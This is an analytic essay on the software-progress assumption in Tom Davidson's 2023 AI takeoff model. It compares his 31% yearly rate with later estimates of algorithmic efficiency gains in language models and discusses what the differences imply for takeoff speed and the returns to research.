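# Software progress in Tom Davidson's AI takeoff model, compared with measured efficiency gains

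## What Davidson's 2023 report assumed about software progress

Forecasters use "AI takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human mental work to being able to do all of it. In June 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report on how many years that would take. He defined takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ending when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. His median estimate was three years, based on a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, in which software, chips, spending and automation reinforce one another.

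One input to the simulation is the pace of software progress, which many papers call algorithmic progress. This is how fast better ideas and algorithms for training reduce the computation needed to produce an AI of a given ability. Davidson assumed that efficiency had historically doubled every 2.5 years, although in the best-known measurement, on image recognition, it doubled every 16 months. He deliberately chose the slower figure and called it conservative.

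### From software to years of takeoff

The model has a single yardstick for AI systems: how much computation it would have taken to train them with the algorithms of 2020. Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. If a lab trains a system in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, and the same system would have needed 10^26 with 2020 methods, the run counts as 10^26. This adjusted quantity is effective compute, and it has three factors:

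effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's model treats software purely as a multiplier on compute. The multiplier is 1 in 2020 and reaches 2 when the same result takes half the FLOP. Davidson acknowledged that this is a strong assumption. It implies that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AGI (AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks) with the ideas of 2020, and that everything researchers have learned since only reduces the amount needed.

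Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add if the rates compound continuously, as Davidson's do. A quantity growing at a continuous rate g increases by a factor of e^g in a year and doubles in 0.693/g years. Software growth of 31% therefore means a factor of 1.36 a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years.

Davidson defined the effective FLOP gap as how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. Takeoff time is roughly this gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. In a simple version of the model with no help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, while developers use a rising share of the world's chips for the largest training run. Growth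 slows to about 0.4 once that share can rise no further. It averages about 0.5, so closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. The full simulation adds delays, which lengthen this to twelve years, and then automation of research, which shortens it to five. The three-year median comes from running the simulation many times over uncertain inputs.

Software growing at 31% a year contributes 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, a third of the slower speed. Doubling that contribution would raise the slower speed from 0.4 to a little over 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The three orders of magnitude that the simple version covers at that speed would then take under six years instead of nearly eight.

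### Where 31% comes from

Davidson could have extended a past trend in a straight line. He preferred to tie software progress to research effort, with what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which discoveries get harder to make as they pile up. The model has one crucial parameter, the returns to research, or r. Each time cumulative research input doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. In growth rates:

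growth of software = r × growth of cumulative research input

A low r means steep diminishing returns. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it, which is 1.7 times when r is 1.25 and 1.3 times when r is 2.5. Research effort therefore has to keep growing to sustain a steady pace of progress.

Estimating r requires a past rate of progress and a past rate of growth in research. For the rate of progress, Davidson relied on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020). They started from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs, mostly from open-source code, until each matched AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, and counted the FLOP each needed. The best 2019 design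 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which is a halving every 16 months over seven years. Most of the saving came from faster learning, as the 2019 design needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the computation.

The AlexNet figure depends somewhat on when training stops. AlexNet had nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44 times to 30. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the detailed text behind the summary, also mislabels the figure as "runtime compute", the computation used to run a trained model. The 16 months in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the page he cited, refer to the computation needed for training. The error doesn't affect his result, because the training figure is the right one for his model. Hernandez and Brown also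 made a rougher check of the computation needed to run trained models and found that efficiency there doubled every 13 to 15 months.

For research effort, Davidson turned to a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who had counted the authors of papers in three branches of machine learning and weighted them by scientists' salaries in their countries. After an adjustment for inflation, input between 2012 and 2020 grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson paired the vision benchmark with the vision researchers. The derivation then runs:

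- A halving every 16 months is growth of 0.693 ÷ 1.33 years, or 52% a year.
- Dividing 52% by 20% gives r of about 2.5.
- Davidson halved this to 1.25.
- He expected research input to grow at 25% a year in future, and 1.25 × 25% is about 31%.

The 25% growth in research input starts only after what Davidson calls "wake up", when investors and governments realise how much advanced AI would be worth to them. In the model this happens once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* put at around 2034. Until then research input grows at about 20% a year, so software improves by 1.25 × 20% = 25% a year. That is a doubling every 2.8 years, close to the rounded 2.5 years that Davidson gave as his historical assumption. The often-quoted 31% was therefore not a forecast for the 2020s.

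Davidson also thought the 20% was probably too high, since new authors are not all full-time researchers and many are young. The formula calls for growth in cumulative input, but Besiroglu's figures are for annual input. If annual input grew more slowly before 2012, the cumulative total grew more slowly than 20%. Both corrections would shrink the number he divided by and so raise r, whereas the halving lowered r.

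### The case for halving, and against it

The discount came from Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy of when AI would transform the economy. Davidson built his framework on that forecast. Cotra had started from the same 16-month figure and lengthened it to between two and three years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her reasoning at length.

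Cotra argued that ImageNet researchers have "strong feedback loops", because they can change something, train a model, and see within days whether the score went up. Nobody can do that for an AI that would transform the economy, because nobody has built one. Any reduction in the compute needed to train it has to come from improvements to image classifiers or language models that happen to carry over. Halving that compute might also require separate advances on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and controlling movement, and the slowest would limit overall progress.

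Davidson also noted a possible selection bias, because the right figure for AGI might be the average over all areas of AI, while people may measure progress mainly in the areas where it is fast. Katja Grace, who surveyed decades of progress in chess, Go and other fields in 2013, had already suggested treating her own estimates as optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract attention and partly because problems with good measures tend to progress faster.

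The strength of the feedback argument seems to depend on how well efficiency gains on today's models carry over to AGI. If methods that let developers train language models with less compute would do roughly the same for AGI, then researchers do get quick feedback, and the case for a discount mostly disappears. If the gains carry over poorly, halving may even be too small a discount. Hernandez and Brown leaned towards the first view, at least for the techniques they had studied. They noted that the main sources of the AlexNet gains were fairly general-purpose, but allowed that the same techniques might do little for, say, certain kinds of reasoning.

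They also made an argument that is nearly the opposite of Cotra's. Their method measures progress only from when a capability first exists, so it leaves out the progress that made the capability possible. Scaling up a 2013 game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times the computation or more. On this view, efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than after, and the 44-fold gain is an underestimate. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra treated sudden breakthroughs separately and her estimate of two to three years covered only steady, incremental improvement. But Davidson's model has a single software term for both kinds of progress.

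The *Takeoff speeds report* contains more evidence on the faster side. Davidson observed that some advances save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so that the cost of training AGI, which would take a very large run, might be falling faster than the cost of matching AlexNet. In a footnote he pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found similar or quicker gains on other tasks, and that people he had spoken to thought recent progress on language models was outpacing ImageNet. In machine translation, for instance, Hernandez and Brown had found a 61-fold gain in three years, a doubling every six months. (Their still faster figures for Go and the video game Dota cover a year or less and mostly reflect the work of single teams, so they count for less.)

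Davidson still halved the rate, to stay consistent with Cotra's *Bio Anchors*. The factor of two is not based on any measurement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, expected some readers to adjust in the other direction, and said that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on the other three main parts.

### How firmly Davidson held the number

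Davidson described the estimates in this part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Undoing the halving, so that r is 2.5, would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. In the summary, he gave a wider range of two to five years for a more aggressive assumption about software. When he ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed, the returns to software research came fourth, behind the compute needed for AGI, the size of the effective FLOP gap, and the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel.

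He also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, in which r varied from 0.8 to 5. Half the draws fell between the low end and the best guess of 1.25, and half between the best guess and the high end, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About a quarter of the draws therefore had r above 2.5, the undiscounted value. With research input growing at 25%, an r of 5 means software doubles every seven months. The range thus included the doubling time of about nine months that *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had estimated for image classification, with a broad margin of error. The headline distribution of takeoff times therefore allowed for much faster software progress than the central case assumed.

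Davidson assumed that software doubles every 2.5 years, but a few pages later, when discussing the step from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he wrote in the summary that software was "already doubling roughly every year, from human efforts alone". The likeliest explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the two figures describe different things. Davidson reported that most measurements in particular domains showed doublings every one to two years, and the yearly figure is at the fast end of that range. The 2.5 years is his discounted guess about training AGI. But the passage on superintelligence defines software as effective FLOP per actual FLOP, the same quantity as in the rest of the model, and applies no discount. In a worked example elsewhere, he used a third value, about two years.

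The inconsistency matters less to the argument than it might seem. Davidson reasoned that AGI would multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold, so that the next doubling would take a month or less. Starting from a doubling time of 2.5 years, a tenfold speed-up gives three months. Superintelligence within a year of AGI would still be conceivable on his assumptions, though by a smaller margin. The passage shows that Davidson used the measured rate when he described software progress as already under way, and the discounted rate for the years leading up to AGI.

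### The modelled rate speeds up

The 25% and 31% figures describe progress from human researchers, so they don't hold throughout the simulation, in which AI gradually takes over the researchers' work. The Full Takeoff Model represents software research as a large set of tasks. Once AI can do half of them, people concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the work done each year, and AI adds more by increasing the amount of work done on its own half. The extra work adds to cumulative research input, which r converts into efficiency. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, Davidson found that this effect becomes significant compared with growing human investment once AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks.

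Across the Monte Carlo runs, the median doubling times for software were:

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Software doubling time | Yearly gain at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 1.27 times |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 1.33 times |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 32 times |

The upper rows are the right comparison for measurements from the 2010s and early 2020s, when people still did nearly all the research. The median path includes a yearly doubling only in the last two years before full automation, when AI does much of the work.

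Halving r has a further effect at the bottom of the table, because r also determines whether software progress can keep accelerating without more chips. Suppose 1,000 AGIs do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips and take a year to double the cumulative research input. Software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, so the same chips can run 2^r times as many AGIs. The next doubling of input takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, the number of AGIs has more than doubled, so they finish this work in less than a year, and each later doubling is faster still. Davidson called this a software singularity. With r at 1.25, there are about 2,400 AGIs after the first year, and the second doubling takes about ten months even if no more are added during it. With r at 2.5, there are over 5,600, and it takes about four months. At 0.8, the bottom of Davidson's range, there are about 1,700,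 so the second doubling takes longer than the first, and progress keeps slowing unless more chips are added.

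## Measured rates and the case that the assumption was too slow

Davidson took his rate from image classifiers when long-run measurements of language models were lacking. Nine months after his report, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.36 times under Davidson's 31% rate. Central estimates published since then range from 3.5 to 20 times a year. The margins of error are very wide, but every central estimate is well above Davidson's rate.

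### An estimate from 231 language models

Hernandez and Brown had retrained each model, but Ho and colleagues worked mostly from published results. Ho's team collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers, ran 25 evaluations themselves, and kept the 231 models whose score, date, size and amount of training data they could establish. The scores measure loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text from WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and Penn Treebank (an older standard collection).

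Their method starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of a model and of its training data:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to the data. To account for software progress, they assumed that a model from a later year performs as if it had more parameters and data than it has, and that this advantage grows exponentially. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

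Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting each version to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the omitted model's score. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. As a cruder check, they looked for later models that used less compute to match GPT-2 or one of two other well-known models. The halving time was between 6 and 15 months, depending on which model was the target.

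The approach came from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu applied it to image classifiers. They credited algorithms with 25–70% of the improvement in performance and found that most of the algorithmic gain came from using compute, rather than data, more efficiently. Their halving time was nine months, much shorter than the 16 months in the AlexNet study, although both concern image classification. Part of the gap between Davidson's source and the later work therefore comes from differences in method, not only from faster progress in language models.

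Scaling still did more than software to improve language models. By the 2024 estimate, software improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Using a technique from game theory, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets. Software's share was small because physical compute grew even faster, doubling roughly every six months, so the small share isn't evidence that software improved slowly.

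### Weak points in the 2024 estimate

The 8.4-month figure covers only pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, so it leaves out gains from later work on the model. The equation also can't separate better algorithms from better data. This matters a good deal when using the rate to measure research progress, but less for Davidson's multiplier, because better algorithms and better data both reduce the compute a developer needs.

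Software and scale also improved together, so their contributions are hard to separate statistically. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the 2024 equation assumes every lab has equally good software in a given year, although some labs clearly have better algorithms than others. If the labs with better algorithms also train on more data, the equation attributes some of the algorithmic gains to data and underestimates software progress. If better algorithms let those labs use less data, it overestimates software progress. In simulations where the true rate was 45% a year, a moderate positive correlation between algorithm quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a negative correlation of the same size produced 93%.

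There is some evidence that the estimate overstates progress. In the fitted equation, loss falls with the amount of data raised to the power 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithms fixed have found an exponent of about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so using the experimental value would cut the growth rate about ninefold and lengthen the 8.4 months to more than six years, far slower than Davidson assumed. A cut of a little over threefold would be enough to bring the estimate down to 31% a year.

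Whitfill called the factor of nine a first-pass figure and noted that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already discussed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of model sizes in their data. Their exponents are close to those of a 2020 scaling law, and the competing laws are hard to tell apart in the middle of that range of model sizes. The cruder check, with its halving times of 6 to 15 months, doesn't use the exponents, though it depends on only a handful of models. The objection seems strong enough to widen the uncertainty a lot, but not to show that the true rate is slow.

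In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author, reviewed the literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The review keeps the central estimate at about 3 times a year, but its interval, recalculated with updated data, is 1.5 to 64 times, compared with the equivalent of 1.8 to 6.3 times originally. Davidson's 1.36 times is below both intervals, although neither allows for the bias that Whitfill described.

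### Estimates since 2024

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a measure closer to what people use AI for than predicting Wikipedia. This was the "time horizon" devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. To estimate how much the time horizon grows from compute alone, they compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same training methods. They attributed any further growth, across all the models with known compute, to software. They estimated software progress at about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. (The Epoch AI review lists it as 3.) The estimate includes some post-training, but it relies on two model families to estimate the effect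 of compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same kind of reasoning with a broader measure. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then fitted:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, k averaged 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6x per year.

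The weakest part of the estimate is k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. If k is lower, software must account for more of the progress. Using only the Llama 2 models gives software progress of 4 times a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20 times, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Across the three model families, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Their alternative methods gave central estimates between 2.7 and 20 times a year.

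The fastest estimate is by Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each level. The median trend across levels was a 16-fold fall a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose, was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

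The average is so much higher than the median largely because of one level, where compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level the average would be about 25. The first model to reach it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got there about a week later with far less compute. The apparent fall came from xAI using much more compute than necessary, not from a huge algorithmic advance that week. A critic objected that Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of its generation, had also used more compute than necessary. Scher reran the analysis without either model, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The two models don't explain the whole result, but the median is clearly the safer estimate.

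I would be a mistake to put even the median straight into Davidson's model.

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. They can do this partly by training on the outputs of the first model that had it. Davidson's effective compute describes the training run that produces the first AGI, and its developers will have no such model to copy.

Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested for this in 2025 by comparing benchmarks on which the leading labs publish results with benchmarks they ignore. Models did better on the first kind, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

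In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho's best guess for software progress, including post-training, was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He added that his answer might change from day to day. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no newer overall estimate as of September 2026.

The last column of the table shows what each central figure would amount to if it held for four years.

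| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Interval | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AlexNet rate, halved | 1.36× | 1.2× to 3.5× (range simulated) | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×, later 1.5× to 64× | 52× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Growth in time horizon beyond the effect of compute | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | 150× |
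| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Growth in benchmark scores beyond the effect of compute | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1,300× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute to match an existing capability | 20× | 2× to 200× | 160,000× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment based on the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10,000× |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed informally in 2025 that software efficiency improves by a factor of about 4 a year. He started from the AlexNet rate of doubling every 16 months, a factor of 1.68 a year, and adjusted it upwards, whereas Cotra and Davidson had adjusted it downwards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that Amodei's figure counts some hardware gains as software.

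### Falling prices

Some widely quoted figures concern the price of using AI. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that efficiency improves about 3-fold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

The first of these measures the price of an answer, which depends on the cost of running a finished model, so it doesn't confirm the 2024 estimate even though it appears to. Davidson's rate concerns the cost of training a model. The two costs can move in opposite directions, since a developer can train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the threefold gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate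 a large one. The 13-fold figure is a fall in total cost, so cheaper chips can also contribute to it. Running costs matter elsewhere in Davidson's framework, but they can't show that 31% was too low.

### What a faster rate does to the forecast

In Davidson's simple version of the model, doubling software efficiency every 8.4 months would raise software's contribution from 0.13 to 0.43 orders of magnitude a year. Effective compute would then grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.4, so growing by three orders of magnitude would take 4.3 years instead of 7.5. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would take about 2.4 years. These figures come from simple arithmetic, not a run of the Full Takeoff Model, and they leave out the delays and the automation of research.

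Scott Alexander made a similar comparison in February 2026, in an Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's *Bio Anchors*, the source of Davidson's discount. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing but had far underestimated algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year instead of 30%. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Software accounts for about three quarters of that shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The figures came from John Crox, who had reviewed Davidson's model in 2025 and found that updated inputs moved AGI to 2030. But Crox took the 200% from Epoch AI, whose researchers produced the 2024 estimate, so Alexander's comparison depends on that estimate and is not separate evidence for it.

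Alexander blamed the choice of benchmark. He argued that matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already found the simplest savings, and that progress is faster on hard tasks. But repeating Davidson's calculation of r, the returns to research, with figures for language suggests that his value was too low because he halved it, not because he used AlexNet. An 8.4-month doubling time is continuous growth of 99% a year. Dividing that by Besiroglu's 36% for the annual growth of language research gives an r of about 2.75, close to the 2.5 that Davidson had before the halving. The 36% covers 2012 to 2020, so r would be lower if research grew faster after that. With research input growing at 25% a year, an r of 2.75 means that software doubles about once a year.

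### A low baseline or an early acceleration

Davidson's model predicts that software progress will speed up once AI does much of the research, so a fast rate in 2025 or 2026 doesn't by itself show that the starting rate was wrong. The 2012–2023 data are better evidence about the starting rate, because people did nearly all the research in those years. If the 8.4-month estimate is even roughly right, the starting rate was too low.

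Those data show little sign of acceleration. Ho and colleagues split them at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the rates before and after. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017. The data included too few models to rule out a modest speed-up.

The evidence of a change after 2023 is stronger, but harder to interpret. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. However, the same test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none, and capability reflects compute as well as software. The researchers linked the faster progress to reasoning models, which were trained in a new way. The rise in estimates from about 3 to about 10 times a year is even weaker evidence, because the higher figure includes post-training and draws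 on different methods. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho thought a recent speed-up was possible but was unsure how fast software had been improving before it.

The model's own timetable is another reason to doubt that AI's help with research explains the higher rates. At 10 times a year, software doubles every 3.6 months. The model's median path reaches that pace only a little over a year before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, when AI already does much of the research. As one sign of how much AI was helping, Epoch AI reported that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very large pieces of work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Most of that rise came after the models in these studies, so a baseline set too low better explains the rates measured up to 2025. The two explanations will be harder to separate for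 rates from 2026 onwards.

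## The case that measured rates overstate what research alone achieves

A measured rate of software progress can be accurate for the past and still be the wrong input for Davidson's model. The model treats compute and software separately, and only research effort improves software. If part of the measured 2.7-fold yearly gain came from running old ideas on bigger computers, using the full rate attributes that part to research. The model would then predict the same gain even if research effort multiplied while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

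### Old ideas on bigger computers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a small transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

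The gains also overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, the design that transformers displaced after 2017, to a modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for innovations the team couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the measured gain.

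Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger. They extrapolated a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Their estimate for 2023 levels, about 10^22 FLOP, was 352 times, even for an early transformer trained with the 2020 recipe.

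Their fitted equations show how this can pass for steady invention. Training can't reduce the loss below about 1.9, and the rest falls as a power of compute, C:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines, and the transformer's is steeper. The horizontal distance between them is the efficiency gain. Because the slopes differ, the gain more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

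Gundlach and colleagues calculated that if nobody had invented anything after the transformer, software would still appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so each year's transformers would have beaten the LSTM by a wider margin than the previous year's. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same models would show no progress. The apparent gain is larger than the 36% a year that Davidson expected from all software research.

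Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of it came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Most of the rest came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Guidance from 2020 had favoured bigger models, but researchers showed in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier guidance wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste grew with scale.

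Davidson's definition makes the problem worse because he measured software against the methods of 2020, when transformers were already standard. His baseline therefore already includes their steeper slope. A rate estimated from 2012 onwards is a good guide to his software term only if researchers keep finding changes as important as the transformer.

### How far the small experiments reach

Anson Ho pointed out in the Epoch AI review that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for LSTMs, but the results were extrapolated to models trained with up to 10^23. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes lead to large errors in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, compared with their original estimate of 22,000. LSTMs may also scale better than the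 experiments suggest, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and made no comparable effort for LSTMs. The finding that two changes produced most of the gain held up when the slopes were varied, so it is more reliable than any particular total.

Earlier experiments pointed the same way. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) described a University of Chicago team's tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Together, three improvements that help at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The team cited savings of 10 to 50 times from the transformer at large scale. But they tested only one model size and relied partly on published work to decide which advances depend on scale, so this is weaker evidence than a measured difference in slopes.

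Scale dependence could also be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that also publishes Davidson's recent work, cites later studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times that grew with compute.

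Using the first version of the Gundlach figures, the same article estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, and would have risen 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. That is still much shorter than Davidson's 2.2 years, but nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

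### Better data

Scale dependence doesn't explain recent progress well. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If the gains came from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, they should have slowed when compute growth did. He thought better data was the likelier cause.

The best-known argument for the role of data is Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge observed that the Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. The main difference is their training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of synthetic text, written by other AI models, covering the mathematics, code and exam-style questions used to judge models.

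Some of this saving comes from how compute is counted. When developers distil a large model into a small one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute, but training it required an already trained BERT.

Millidge presented the argument as an impression from working in the field and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with compute held fixed. Patel and Han ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut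 it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, well below what multiplying the two gains would give.

These runs were also small, and data may matter less in large ones. Bad text uses up capacity that a small model needs more than a large one does, and strict filtering leaves too little text to train a large model. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, and including them could raise the figure.

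Scale dependence seems to explain Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate better than training data does, because that estimate used loss on ordinary text, where exam-style training data should help less. Data probably matters more for the later estimates, which used benchmarks.

Steven Byrnes combined both explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and concluded that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. Apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, he credited better learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, about 30% a year. That rate is close to Davidson's assumption, but it excludes data, which Davidson's software term includes.

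Byrnes also checked the argument against nanochat, a small open project that can train a model to match GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, or about 600 times as much. Byrnes tentatively attributed a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to data, 5 to learning algorithms and 2.5 to tuning the code to the chips. Data and algorithms together account for a factor of 40, or 1.7 times a year, almost exactly the AlexNet rate before Davidson halved it. This breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes has never trained a language model, but it shows that a large fall in cost is compatible with fairly slow progress in algorithms.

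### What this does to r

These doubts also apply to r, the returns to research. The rate from Ho and colleagues gives an r of 2.75 with 36% growth in language research, but about 5, the top of Davidson's simulated range, with the 20% growth in research input that he used. The table keeps the 36% and changes only the rate of software progress.

| Rate of software progress | Yearly gain | Implied r |
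|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 2.75 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains they could account for | 2.1× | 2.1 |
| Forethought, training runs held at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | 1.75 |
| Patel and Han, models and data together | 1.57× | 1.25 |
| Byrnes, learning algorithms after the transformer | 1.3× | 0.7 |

Patel and Han's rate gives exactly Davidson's 1.25 by coincidence, but the spread in r matters because it includes values on both sides of 1. Above 1, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would keep speeding up their own progress. If r is 3, each doubling of software takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first took 30 days, the next three would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows.

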